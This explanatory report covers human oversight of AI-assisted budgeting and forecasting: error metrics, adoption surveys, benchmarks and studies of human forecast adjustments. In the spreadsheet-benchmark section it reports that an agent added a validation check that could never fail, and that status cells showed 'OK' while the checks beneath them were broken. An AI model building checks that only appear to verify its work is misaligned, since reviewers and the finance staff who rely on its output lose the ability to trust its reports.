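# Human oversight of AI-assisted financial forecasting and planning

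## What does AI do in budgeting and forecasting, and where do people come in?

Financial planning means estimating what an organisation will earn and spend, deciding where its money should go, and checking afterwards how far results differed from the plan. In companies, a finance team does most of this work, which is called financial planning and analysis (FP&A). Governments have budget offices for the same job. Statistical software has helped with the estimates for decades. Since about 2023, finance teams have also started using language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the rest of the work, including building spreadsheets, filling in draft budgets and writing explanations of the figures for management.

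A person still approves the result. Human oversight here means whatever that person and their colleagues do to ensure that people can challenge a drafted number before the organisation acts on it. Researchers have studied very little of this in AI-assisted budgeting. Most of the evidence comes from related settings: demand planning (forecasting how many units customers will order), laboratory forecasting tasks, banks' reviews of their own models, and government budgets. How well it applies to AI-assisted budgeting varies from case to case.

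### Forecast, budget and target

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, such as next quarter's revenue. A budget is an approved allocation of money for a period, and a target is a result that management wants. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes planning as what people do to make their forecasts match their targets. A gap between forecast and target is therefore useful, because there would be little to plan without one.

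Suppose a company's board has approved a budget that assumes $110 million of first-quarter revenue, the sales director earns a bonus if revenue reaches $115 million, and the finance team forecasts $104 million. If someone enters the budgeted $110 million as the forecast, it no longer shows the $6 million shortfall, and the company keeps hiring as though it will have the money. If next year's target is based on this year's forecast, the sales director benefits from forecasting low, and the target becomes too easy. The company then allocates money in the next budget using figures that people don't fully believe.

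The economist Michael Jensen made the best-known version of this argument in *Paying People to Lie* (2003). He wrote that paying people by how their results compare with a budget or target leads both superiors and subordinates to lie when they draw up the budget, which removes the unbiased information that the parts of an organisation need to coordinate. Consensus meetings can also bias forecasts. O'Reilly's *The Value of a Good Forecasting Process* describes long meetings in which people with conflicting incentives confuse the forecast with goals, targets and plans, and settle on a political compromise.

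The obvious remedy is to keep separate numbers for separate purposes. Accounting researchers have long recommended this for budgets, but most firms do not do it. Arnold and Artz (2019), in *The use of a single budget or separate budgets*, surveyed management accounting executives to find out why. They found a trade-off, because a budget for judging performance loses credibility when it differs from the one used for planning. Firms that start the year with a single budget also often revise it differently for the two purposes during the year. In a laboratory experiment, Arnold and Gillenkirch (2015), in *Using negotiated budgets for planning and performance evaluation*, found that subordinates cooperated more when their superior had only one budget, and that this outweighed the lost flexibility. Both studies weaken the case for always keeping two budgets, but neither gives a reason to let the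 target determine the forecast.

### One forecast from data to result

The company's first-quarter forecast starts with data on past revenue, open orders, prices and the calendar. An analyst decides which past data to use, for instance whether to exclude a one-off contract or a quarter in which a plant closed. This is the first point where a person can intervene, and it is easy to forget later, when the forecast looks finished. The planning professionals in a 2026 survey of 475 respondents spent 47% of their time collecting and validating data, according to *Closing the AI Readiness Gap in 2026* (Rudakova, 2026).

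A statistical model or AI then turns the data into a baseline forecast, which is the forecast before anyone changes it. Here it is $98 million. People choose the model and its inputs, and they can check its past performance and send the forecast back.

The analyst writes down her own estimate, $108 million, before opening the model's output. She knows that a customer has promised a large order. After seeing the model's baseline of $98 million, she settles on $104 million, so her adjustment (the change a person makes to the baseline) is plus $6 million. If she records the size of the adjustment and the reason for it, others can test both. A reviewer who did not make the forecast might ask how firm the promise is, or whether the baseline already allows for such orders, since the model's historical data probably contains some.

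The number then goes to the approver, the named person who accepts the final number and is accountable for it. In this company, that is the chief financial officer (CFO), who can accept $104 million, change it or refuse it. She accepts it, and the quarter later closes at $100 million.

Hurried teams are most tempted to skip comparing the forecast with the actual result. The baseline missed by $2 million and the approved forecast by $4 million, so the adjustment made the forecast worse. Its forecast value added, the amount by which a step in the process reduces error, was negative. One quarter is not enough to assess the analyst's judgement, because the order may have slipped by a week.

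Teams repeat this cycle often and under time pressure. FP&A Trends (2025), a group that surveys planning professionals every year, found that 46% forecast monthly and 40% quarterly, and that 29% needed more than ten business days to produce a forecast. Budgets pass through similar stages more slowly. The Association for Financial Professionals (2026) reported from its benchmarking survey that they take an average of 8.7 weeks, the same as three years earlier despite new planning software. Budgets are also harder to evaluate afterwards. A department that receives $5 million will tend to spend all of it, so a close match between budget and outcome may show only that people kept to their allocation.

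### Three kinds of tool

"AI" in this work covers at least three things, and a reviewer has different material to examine in each.

Machine-learning models are the oldest of these tools. They look for relationships in numerical data and extend them forward, usually to produce a baseline forecast. *How AI Is Transforming FP&A* (2025), an FP&Trends Group paper sponsored by the consultancy EY, cites Microsoft's CFO for Thailand and Vietnam, who described a model good enough to become the benchmark that his team then adjusts from its own knowledge. A reviewer can check such a model's input data and list of drivers, compare its past forecasts with actual results from periods outside its training data, and change one input to see how far the output moves. Running the model again with the same data and settings should give the same number. However, the reviewer often cannot get an explanation in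 business terms, because a model that combines hundreds of inputs may have none that fits in a sentence.

Language-model assistants take requests in ordinary language and return text, formulas or spreadsheets. Finance teams ask them why operating costs jumped last month, or have them draft the commentary on variances, the gaps between planned and actual figures. A reviewer can read the formulas cell by cell and trace each figure in the commentary back to the accounts. Much of the output ends up in familiar spreadsheets. Vena, which sells planning software, found that 90% of the finance professionals it surveyed use Excel for at least some modelling and reporting. The explanations need closer scrutiny than the formulas, because an assistant can write a plausible reason for a variance without any information about its cause. Asking it to explain its answer produces more text of the same kind,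 not a record of the calculation. Several finance teams told the FP&A Trends Group that some outputs were imprecise.

The same paper describes budget seeding, in which AI fills in 70% to 80% of a budget's values from historical trends, market data and live forecasts. One company seeds its research and development budget this way so that its analysts can spend their time testing assumptions. That may be a good use of analysts, but seeding also puts forecasts directly into the budget, and last year's spending pattern becomes next year's allocation unless someone decides otherwise.

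Agents carry out several steps on their own. KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026) defines them as systems that can plan, reason, act and learn with full or partial autonomy to reach a goal. IBM, a vendor, lists data ingestion, budget analysis and writing narrative among their uses in planning. An agent given the first-quarter forecast could pull the accounts, run a machine-learning model, change an assumption, run it again and write the commentary before anyone checked its work. The analyst could then step in only at the end, instead of between steps. An error in the first step passes through all the others and is hard to detect from the final figure alone, so a reviewer needs a log of the data the agent used, the files it changed and the runs it discarded, along with a list of the actions it may take without permission.

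Products combine the three. An assistant may call a machine-learning model in the background, so a reviewer who sees only the chat window may not know whether the assistant or the model produced the number.

### Measuring error and reliance

Mean absolute percentage error is the average size of the miss, as a percentage of the actual result:

Mean absolute percentage error = (100 / n) × the sum over n periods of |actual − forecast| / |actual|

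Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. The usual gauge is the mean error:

Mean error = (1 / n) × the sum over n periods of (forecast − actual)

A positive mean error indicates that forecasts run too high, and a negative one that they run too low. The textbook chapter *Error measures* distinguishes bias, which is whether forecasts are on target on average, from accuracy, which is how close they come to the actual results. A full year of figures for the invented company, in millions of dollars, shows the difference.

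| Quarter | Baseline | Approved | Actual | Baseline error | Approved error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98 | 104 | 100 | −2 (2%) | +4 (4%) |
| Second | 126 | 132 | 120 | +6 (5%) | +12 (10%) |
| Third | 76 | 84 | 80 | −4 (5%) | +4 (5%) |
| Fourth | 120 | 120 | 125 | −5 (4%) | −5 (4%) |

The baseline has a mean absolute percentage error of 4% and a mean error of −$1.25 million. The approved forecast has a mean absolute percentage error of 5.75% and a mean error of +$3.75 million. In this invented year, the adjustments made the forecast less accurate and biased it upwards, which is the pattern to look for when checking whether the sales target has influenced the forecast.

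Weisstein notes in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that percentage error is undefined when the actual value is zero and can be unstable near zero. It also causes trouble with data that can change sign, so it is usually safe to use for revenue but often not for profit or net cash flow. The level of detail also affects how impressive an accuracy figure is. One telecoms company told the FP&A Trends Group that it had reached 99.9% forecast accuracy within six months of adopting AI. That would be far more impressive for individual products than for total revenue, where misses on different products cancel out.

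Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The analyst began at 108, saw a baseline of 98 and finished at 104, so her weight on advice was (104 − 108) / (98 − 108), or 0.4. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the model, and 1 would mean she adopted its number. Calculating this weight requires an estimate she made before seeing the advice. Laboratory researchers routinely collect that first estimate, but a company has it only if someone asks for it.

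Weight on advice also doesn't show whether moving toward the advice was wise. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that the person should have rejected or changed, and under-reliance means rejecting or changing one that they should have accepted. In hindsight, the best weight was 0.8, which would have put the analyst's forecast at exactly $100 million. But judging her reliance fairly would require many forecasts and some account of what she could have known at the time.

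### How many organisations use these tools

Estimates of the share of finance teams using AI in 2026 range from about one in eight to three in four, and nearly all come from consultancies and software sellers. The *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* (2026) from Protiviti, a consultancy, reports that 77% of finance organisations use AI. *Study Shows AI Adoption Rapidly Accelerating Across Core Finance Processes* (2026) comes from The Hackett Group, which sells AI consulting. The lowest figure is from the 2026 FP&A Trends Survey, which Chatterjee (2026), in *The Readiness Gap*, summarised for its sponsor OneStream, a planning-software company. Drivetrain, another planning-software company, ran the poll behind Accounting Today's *FP&A pros anticipate AI-driven headcount reductions*.

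| Source | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Protiviti | 902 finance leaders worldwide, second quarter of 2026 | 77% use AI in finance; 76% of those use it for forecasting |
| KPMG | 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries, March 2026 | 76% use AI in financial planning |
| The Hackett Group | Not stated in its March 2026 release | 19% are scaling AI for planning and forecasting; 22% are piloting it |
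| Chatterjee | 475 finance professionals, 2026 | 12% use machine learning in forecasting; 21% use generative AI |
| Accounting Today | 258 planning professionals, undated | 57% use AI for reports and commentary; 28% for forecasting and planning |

Forecasting is the most common use of AI in Protiviti's results. Among organisations that use AI, 76% use it for forecasting, up from 58% a year earlier, which comes to about 59% of all respondents. That is still nearly five times the 12% in the FP&A Trends Survey, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. Protiviti asked about AI of any sort, including generative AI and agents, while the 12% covers only machine learning. A team that asks a chatbot to check its growth assumptions could therefore count in Protiviti's figure but not in the FP&A Trends figure.

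The surveys also had different respondents. CFOs and finance vice presidents made up 37% of Protiviti's sample, while budgeting or planning managers, who would know how the forecast is produced, accounted for only 3%. Technology and financial services firms supplied 58% of KPMG's respondents, and KPMG cautions that this affects its headline adoption figures.

*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 60% of firms invested in AI in 2025, including 80% of large firms and around half of small ones. It draws on about 750 responses from financial executives, collected by two Federal Reserve banks and Duke University, which have no AI product to sell. The figures cover investment across the whole firm, and a finance team can use a free chatbot without investing anything, so use in finance could be higher. Still, they suggest that the 77% figure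 describes larger companies better than ordinary ones. Together, the surveys support at most the conclusion that a majority of large finance functions use AI somewhere, and that a much smaller group, perhaps one in five or fewer, has built it into routine forecasting.

The share of finance functions using AI rose from 37% in 2023 to 58% in 2024, but only to 59% in mid-2025, according to surveys by the research and advisory company Gartner (2025). The 204 finance leaders Gartner (2026) surveyed in March 2026 rated forecasting among the uses with the lowest impact. Figures for agents conflict even more than the rest. A third of the 431 finance leaders in Vena's survey had fully integrated agents into planning, according to WICPA's *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (2026). Yet Rudakova reports that only 15% of the FP&A Trends respondents expected to use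 any within six months.

In a small poll of planners by the vendor Drivetrain, 93% used public chatbots and 17% used specialised planning programs. Many reviewers are therefore likely to be checking a paragraph or a spreadsheet from a general-purpose chatbot, with no record of past errors to consult. Only 22% of the planners polled had a detailed company policy on using AI.

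## How accurate are AI forecasts and budgets, and what do they get wrong?

In a 2026 test on large technology companies, most AI methods given past revenue were off by 6% to 10% on average when forecasting the next quarter's revenue, about the same as a good statistical method. Language models are less accurate than specialised models when forecasting further ahead. They do worse still at building a complete financial model from scratch. In an October 2026 test of this, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 16% of tasks. A reviewer needs to know the kinds of error as well as their size, because only some are visible in the spreadsheet.

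### Revenue, earnings and sales forecasts

Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *CAME*, compared ways of forecasting next-quarter revenue for 12 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. Each method produced 336 forecasts. Some methods were given management guidance, the forecast a company publishes about itself.

| Method | Information used | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
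| CAME (revises a statistical baseline) | Past revenue, guidance, company documents | 5.8% |
| Language model | Past revenue, guidance | 6.3% |
| Statistical baseline | Past revenue, guidance where available | 6.7% |
| Language model | Past revenue | 9.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained forecasting model) | Past revenue | 9.5% |
| TimeGPT-1 (pretrained forecasting model) | Past revenue | 9.7% |
| Language model | Transcript of the earnings call | 11.9% |
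| Language model | Regulatory filing | 31.3% |

The language model and the two specialised forecasting models were about equally accurate when given only past revenue. Adding company guidance cut the language model's error by a third, so the information mattered more than the choice of model. A finance team already has the knowledge behind its own company's guidance, so the result suggests giving the model that knowledge. The error figures may not apply to smaller companies with shorter or messier records.

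Over longer horizons, specialised models forecast more accurately than general-purpose language models. In *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma*, Johnson, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Forma, to forecast 78 lines of a company's accounts up to five years ahead. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, among others, and hid the companies' names from all the models. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in actual changes that a forecast explains, where zero means no better than assuming the average change. One quarter ahead, Forma scored 38.0% and the best language model, Opus 4.8, scored 32.5%. Five years ahead, the scores were 23.7% and 7.8%. A random forest, a machine-learning method from 2001, also beat every language model overall.

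However, the language models' average error was hardly larger than Forma's. R² penalises large errors heavily, which explains much of the gap. A one-year budget is also near the short end of this range, where the models differ least.

Comparisons with human forecasters are rarer. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on forecasting next-quarter earnings per share from American companies' quarterly filings. The strongest beat the median stock analyst on roughly 40% to 43% of forecasts, so the analyst was usually more accurate. These models have 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are much weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the result is weak evidence of how current versions of Claude or GPT would perform.

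Tuning a model on a retailer's own data still improves forecasts of product sales. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026), the average of two tuned models' forecasts was more accurate than every untuned model on every data set. On one data set, Google's pretrained TimesFM had an error of 0.482, lower than either tuned model alone (0.490 and 0.494) but higher than their averaged forecast (0.469). Another pretrained model, Timestral, greatly overestimated painkiller sales, with an error of 13.892 against 0.723 for TimesFM. A company with no data scientists may still do well with a pretrained model. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a test on ten continuously updated data sets, pretrained models consistently beat classical statistical methods without any tuning.

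None of these studies compared AI with a company's own finance team, so they don't show whether AI would beat the forecast a CFO already receives. A finance team knows about promised orders and planned price rises, but it may also have a target to defend.

### The Vlerick budgeting simulation

The closest thing to a direct test of AI budgeting is a management simulation that Emma Willems and Kristof Stouthuysen ran at Vlerick Business School in Belgium. They described it in *How AI can help your company set a budget* (Harvard Business Review, 2024). Experienced managers took charge of a fictional car-parts maker. They chose a strategy, such as operational excellence or leadership in innovation, and matching performance indicators. They then allocated budgets over several cycles, with feedback on results, while an algorithm allocated budgets from the same information.

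The managers and the algorithm both improved with practice, and the algorithm consistently allocated money better. But its advantage depended on the indicators the managers had picked. When these didn't fit the managers' strategy, the algorithm improved the scores on those indicators but often failed to serve the strategy. For example, if a company wants to lead on innovation but measures itself on unit cost, an algorithm could improve its score by moving money from research into making production cheaper.

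Willems and Stouthuysen conclude that AI should replace managers in short-term allocation and that human insight is irreplaceable in strategy. The simulation did not test the claim about strategy, because managers chose every strategy and every indicator, so there was no AI-chosen strategy to compare with theirs. Testing it would require letting an AI set strategy for some companies and managers for others, then following both groups long enough to see which did better. Badly chosen indicators might also mislead a human who used them to allocate money.

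Even the allocation result needs some caution. A simulated company responds to spending according to programmed rules, and an algorithm can learn those rules over repeated cycles. A real company usually sets only one budget a year, and a recession or a new competitor may change the results. Neither the article nor the school's later summary, Stouthuysen (2025), reports how many managers took part, what kind of algorithm they faced or how large its lead was.

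### Extrapolation and optimism

Language models tend to assume that recent trends will continue. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. Across 1,283 such contests, it favoured stocks that had recently done well. In this data, those stocks tended to fall back, so following the rankings would have been worse than ignoring them. Human players in the same contests made a similar mistake.

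GPT-4o was also too optimistic. For 500 randomly chosen cases, its forecasts of the next month's return averaged 2.0%, compared with an actual average of 1.12% and an average of 1.38% in the historical data it had received. Chen and colleagues also asked the model for ranges that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Its ranges did so 69% of the time, while ranges taken directly from the historical data would have done so 78% of the time. In the paper's first version, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported 76.9% for the model and said it judged risk better than people do, so anyone relying on that version will overrate the model's ability to judge risk.

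When Chen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro monthly returns for the American stock market, both models extrapolated in much the same way. The optimism figures are for GPT-4o. Several changes to the instructions helped a little, and the best reduced extrapolation by about 30%. All three models are now old, so these results may or may not apply to the models that finance teams use at the end of 2026.

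Stock returns are unusual to forecast because past returns are such a poor guide to future ones. Revenue often follows its recent trend, so extrapolating it can be sensible. But when Chen and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, they got very similar results, which suggests that the label doesn't cause the extrapolation. If a company's sales grew by 2%, 3% and then 9% because of a one-off contract, a reviewer should check whether the forecast assumes that 9% growth will continue.

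### Errors a reviewer has to catch

A model learns from past data, so it fails when conditions change. If a customer that supplies a fifth of revenue leaves in March, a model trained on the previous three years will keep forecasting that customer's orders. Zillow, the American property company, closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its price forecasts failed in an unusual housing market. Good test results are weak evidence that a model can handle such changes if the test period was calm. *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers* (2026) warns that its results come from pre-pandemic data and do not test performance under sudden change.

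Language models can at least react to a change once it appears in the data. In one example from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), average demand doubled from 100 to 200 units in period 16. By period 18 the model had treated the change as lasting, and it later raised its forecast to 220. A two-period delay may be fine for a shop that reorders daily, but in a quarterly forecast it means half a year.

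Some facts are missing from the data. The analyst in the earlier example knew that a customer had promised a large order, but a model could have used that promise only if someone had entered it. Public companies' guidance gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge helps. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the statistical baseline missed by 4.1% when a company had published a numerical revenue forecast and by 13.1% when it had not, although companies that give no guidance may also be harder to forecast.

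Newer tools can search documents and the web for missing facts, but the search can go wrong too. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity monthly from April 2025 to January 2026 by having them score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. One answer used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German recruitment company, instead of those of Amadeus IT, a Spanish travel-technology company. Another combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price.

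Another problem, lookahead bias, can make a model look much better in testing than it will be in use. If a team asks a model trained in 2025 to "forecast" a public company's 2023 sales, the model may simply reproduce a figure from its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's performance before and after the date when its training data ends (December 2023 for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta). A sharp drop after that date suggests that the earlier results came partly from memory. Hiding company names, as Johnson and colleagues did, also helps with this problem.

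Using a newer model doesn't remove lookahead bias, and its later training cutoff leaves fewer recent quarters for a fair test. A company's unpublished figures are safer to test on because they probably aren't in the training data, but that data may still cover the recession or price shock that drove them.

Newer models have improved most clearly on spreadsheet errors, and their remaining mistakes are easiest to describe there. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on 101 tasks that required building a financial spreadsheet from scratch, including budgeting and planning models. The hardest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a spreadsheet had to contain the right answers and meet nearly all of up to 125 other standards, such as having formulas that another person can follow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through the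 company's Codex tool, had the highest pass rate, at 16%.

Top agents largely solve the easy tasks. Judged on accuracy alone, the best agent got 59% of the medium and harder tasks right and 45% of the hard ones. The scoring is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole task, and one task has 130 questions. Still, a CFO who receives a complicated model from an agent should expect at least one wrong number in it about half the time.

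Misread instructions caused 44% of the inaccurate spreadsheets. Some agents, for example, entered a full month's salary twice a month because the company paid its staff every two weeks. A lack of professional judgement caused another 28%. One agent compared actual gross profit, including other operating income, with a budget figure that excluded it, so a difference in definition would look like good or bad performance. Building or delivery errors, such as broken formulas or a payroll-tax payment entered as money coming in, caused most of the rest.

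Errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for 47% of the failures among weaker agents and 13% among the Claude and GPT agents. Poeltl and colleagues found that these stronger agents did not make fewer misreadings or errors of judgement. Reviewers will therefore find fewer errors than they used to by looking for broken formulas, and more by comparing the spreadsheet with the original request.

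The agents' own checks are unreliable. In one spreadsheet, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. That check could not fail, because an average always lies within that range. In dozens of other spreadsheets, the overall status cell could show "OK" while some of the checks beneath it were broken.

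Fluent explanations make all these errors harder to notice. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe a "fluency trap", in which a persuasive explanation hides a bad calculation. One model produced a weighted score of 0.71 when its own inputs gave 0.56. Another model's reply acknowledged and corrected a mistake in a company's return on equity, but the model kept using the wrong figure. A reviewer who read only the text would have thought the mistake was fixed.

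The wording of a document can also affect the forecast more than the facts in it. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) tested six small models on artificial earnings announcements in which the commentary's tone carried no information. In five of the models, tone affected the forecast more than whether earnings had beaten expectations. All six have under 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that larger models have the same weakness, though it is a reason to test them for it.

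During their ten-month test, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw newer versions of the models make fewer arithmetic errors, invent fewer figures and state their assumptions more clearly. All the broad kinds of error still occurred in January 2026, and the paper gives no error rates to show how much they had fallen. When a person reviewed the models' reasoning and made them fix mistakes, the stocks they favoured beat the market by 3.0% a month, up from 2.2%. But the share of all stocks that they correctly expected to beat or trail the market fell from 57.9% to 57.1%. Ten months is too short to tell whether either result would last.

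### Agents that revise a baseline

Planners have traditionally adjusted statistical forecasts for holidays, promotions and other events. In 2026, researchers began giving this job to language-model agents that have to record their evidence. Liao, Wang and colleagues built such a system at the travel company Trip.com and tested it on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route (*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, 2026).

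TimesFM first produces a baseline forecast, which the agent cannot overwrite. The agent then looks up holidays, past sales and notes on its earlier mistakes. If it finds a reason to change the forecast, it can multiply, add to or cap the values for a range of dates, or replace the values for individual days. Each change goes into a log with its dates, reason, evidence and confidence score, so a reviewer can question one adjustment without rejecting the whole forecast.

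The agent's main success came at Spring Festival, when sales on the route fall sharply. Its mean absolute percentage error for the holiday period was 33%, compared with 263% for TimesFM and 156% for Prophet, an older forecasting tool that had the holiday dates. Over a longer forecast of 126 days, the agent's percentage error was 19%, compared with 27% for Prophet, but its average error in tickets was slightly larger than Prophet's.

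The log also shows that the winning adjustment was simple. For Spring Festival, the agent mostly copied sales from the same days of the previous year's holiday. A short formula or a planner with the previous year's figures could have done the same, but Liao and colleagues tested neither. The same nine days also appear in two published log entries, once as working days before the holiday and once as the holiday itself. A careful reviewer could catch that inconsistency, which is a good reason to keep the log.

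Learning from past mistakes helped only some of the time. In a small test on ordinary weeks, access to notes on earlier forecasts raised the agent's error from 12.4% to 13.2% in one week and cut it from 8.0% to 5.2% in the next.

The CAME system from Wu and colleagues applies a similar idea to company revenue. A language model extracts short pieces of evidence from company documents and notes whether each should raise or lower revenue. Fixed rules, informed by the errors of earlier forecasts, then turn that evidence into an adjustment to the baseline, or leave the baseline unchanged if the evidence is too weak. The error fell most for companies that had published no guidance, from 13.1% to 8.1%. For companies that had published a numerical forecast, it fell only from 4.1% to 3.7%.

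Evidence in a log can still be wrong. Two of the researchers and a colleague checked 120 pieces of CAME's evidence against the source documents. Of the 110 whose direction they could judge, CAME had 86 right and 10 reversed, recording good news for revenue as bad or bad news as good. A reviewer who checked only that each adjustment had a source would have missed those 10 errors.

Starting from a sensible number doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast either. When Wang and colleagues had their models start with the analysts' average and adjust it, the share of forecasts within the analysts' range rose from 41% to 60%, but so did the average error against actual earnings. CAME's stricter limits on adjustments may explain why it did better, though the two studies also used different models and forecast different things.

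## Do people's changes make a computer forecast better?

People's changes sometimes make a computer forecast better. In the largest set of records, which covers about 147,000 forecasts, changes improved accuracy for only just over half of products. A change helps when the person knows about a coming event that isn't in the data, but makes the forecast less accurate when the person is reacting to random movements.

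Nearly all of this evidence concerns demand for individual products, not whole budgets. A demand planner may revise hundreds of forecasts a month and soon learn how accurate each one was, while a finance team may revise only a few dozen lines. Many of the computer forecasts also came from ordinary statistical software, not AI. People's habits in changing forecasts are therefore probably more likely to carry over to finance than the percentages are.

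### Measuring what each step adds

Forecast value added is the error that each step of a forecasting process removes. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, compares measuring it to a drug trial. A company tests each step against the one before it, and tests the whole process against a naive forecast, which serves as the placebo. The naive forecast usually assumes that the next period will repeat the last one, so it takes almost no effort to produce.

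Suppose a company sold 120 units last month, which makes 120 the naive forecast for this month. The AI baseline is 108. An analyst raises it to 112 after talking to the sales team, an executive raises it to 118, and the company sells 100.

| Step | Forecast | Error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 120 | 20 | – |
| AI baseline | 108 | 8 | +12 |
| Analyst | 112 | 12 | −4 |
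| Executive | 118 | 18 | −6 |

Because the actual result is 100, each unit of error is also one percentage point. The model cut the naive forecast's error by 12 points, and the two people's changes added 10 back. A company that compared only the naive and final forecasts would see a 2-point improvement and think its process was working.

A step's score also depends on the forecast it started from. If the analyst had handed over a forecast of 90, the executive's extra 6 units would have improved it.

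The calculation is easy, but it requires a company to keep every version of the forecast. The company can reconstruct the naive forecast later from past sales, but a baseline that someone has overwritten is harder to recover, especially if it came from a chatbot that might answer the same question differently.

An average can hide poor forecasts for individual products. At Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer-goods company, the statistical forecast was 5 points better than the naive one on average, and people's changes then made it 2 points worse. Yet for many individual products the statistical forecast was considerably worse than the naive one. Tempur-Pedic, a mattress maker, used the measure to change how salespeople took part. It stopped making them adjust every forecast and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. Gilliland reports that they made fewer frivolous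 changes, but he gives no accuracy figures, and he worked for a company that sells forecasting software.

### What demand planners' changes achieved

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, people's changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

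*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the four companies, all based in Britain: a food manufacturer, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. On average, the companies changed 75% of their statistical forecasts, and the food manufacturer changed 91%. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month.

Changing the computer's forecasts cut the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points at the three companies other than the retailer. Making only the downward changes would have cut it by more than 20 points. Over a third of the upward changes went the wrong way, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and the company sells 580.

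Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes do better because planners may have to defend them to senior managers, and so usually have a good reason for making them. Planners seem to make many small changes just to show that they have looked at the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor record of upward changes on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

The error measure, mean absolute percentage error, may also explain part of that record. A forecast can be too low by at most 100% of actual sales, but too high by several hundred per cent. The measure therefore penalises bad upward changes more heavily, which may inflate the 20-point figure, but it can't explain why so many upward changes went in the wrong direction.

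Upward changes raised the retailer's forecast error from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out and recording that as the forecast. A finance team can make the same mistake by recording a cautious cost estimate, which includes a reserve, as its forecast of costs. Scoring people's changes makes sense only when everyone is estimating the same thing.

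The newer and larger study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to people's changes. It pooled data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products, although results varied between data sets. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically helped, particularly when large.

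Random changes would probably have done worse than that, because even a change in the right direction can go too far. So the planners seem to have known something useful. But Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners appeared to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) quotes an earlier version of the paper that names some of these cues: the current system forecast, the previous error and the previous adjustment. A planner who had raised a forecast last time tended to raise it again. None of the data sets recorded the planners' reasons, so this interpretation rests only on what they did.

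Correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' usual bias made the forecasts more accurate, which suggests that a company can keep its planners' knowledge while removing some of their optimism. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) found that how a company combines human judgement with a model also affects how much the judgement helps.

The finding about downward changes may not apply to financial forecasts. Demand planners seem to have lowered forecasts mainly when they had realistic grounds. But a sales director may lower a revenue forecast to get an easier target, so a downward change may deserve as much questioning as an upward one.

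### Experiments with more and less human involvement

Researchers can use company records to compare a forecast before and after someone changed it, but not to find out what would have happened if the company had divided the work differently. Two field experiments help answer that question.

In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) worked with a multinational maker of consumer goods that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. They randomly assigned 1,888 products to three levels of human involvement for 50 weeks. For 873 products, a machine-learning system made the forecasts alone. For another 746, forecasters could intervene in the two main steps of the process, which set the retailer's share of demand and the weight given to the retailer's own forecast. For the remaining 269, they could intervene in all six steps, from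 checking the data to releasing the result. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience.

The table gives the estimated average error as a percentage of actual demand. New products are those launched less than six months earlier.

| Products | Forecast horizon | System alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2 weeks | 81% | 100% | 199% |
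| New | 13 weeks | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established | 2 weeks | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established | 13 weeks | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Having people in every step more than doubled the error for new products, both two and 13 weeks ahead, but halved it for established products 13 weeks ahead. Limited involvement worked best for established products two weeks ahead. For new products, it made no statistically significant difference compared with leaving the system alone.

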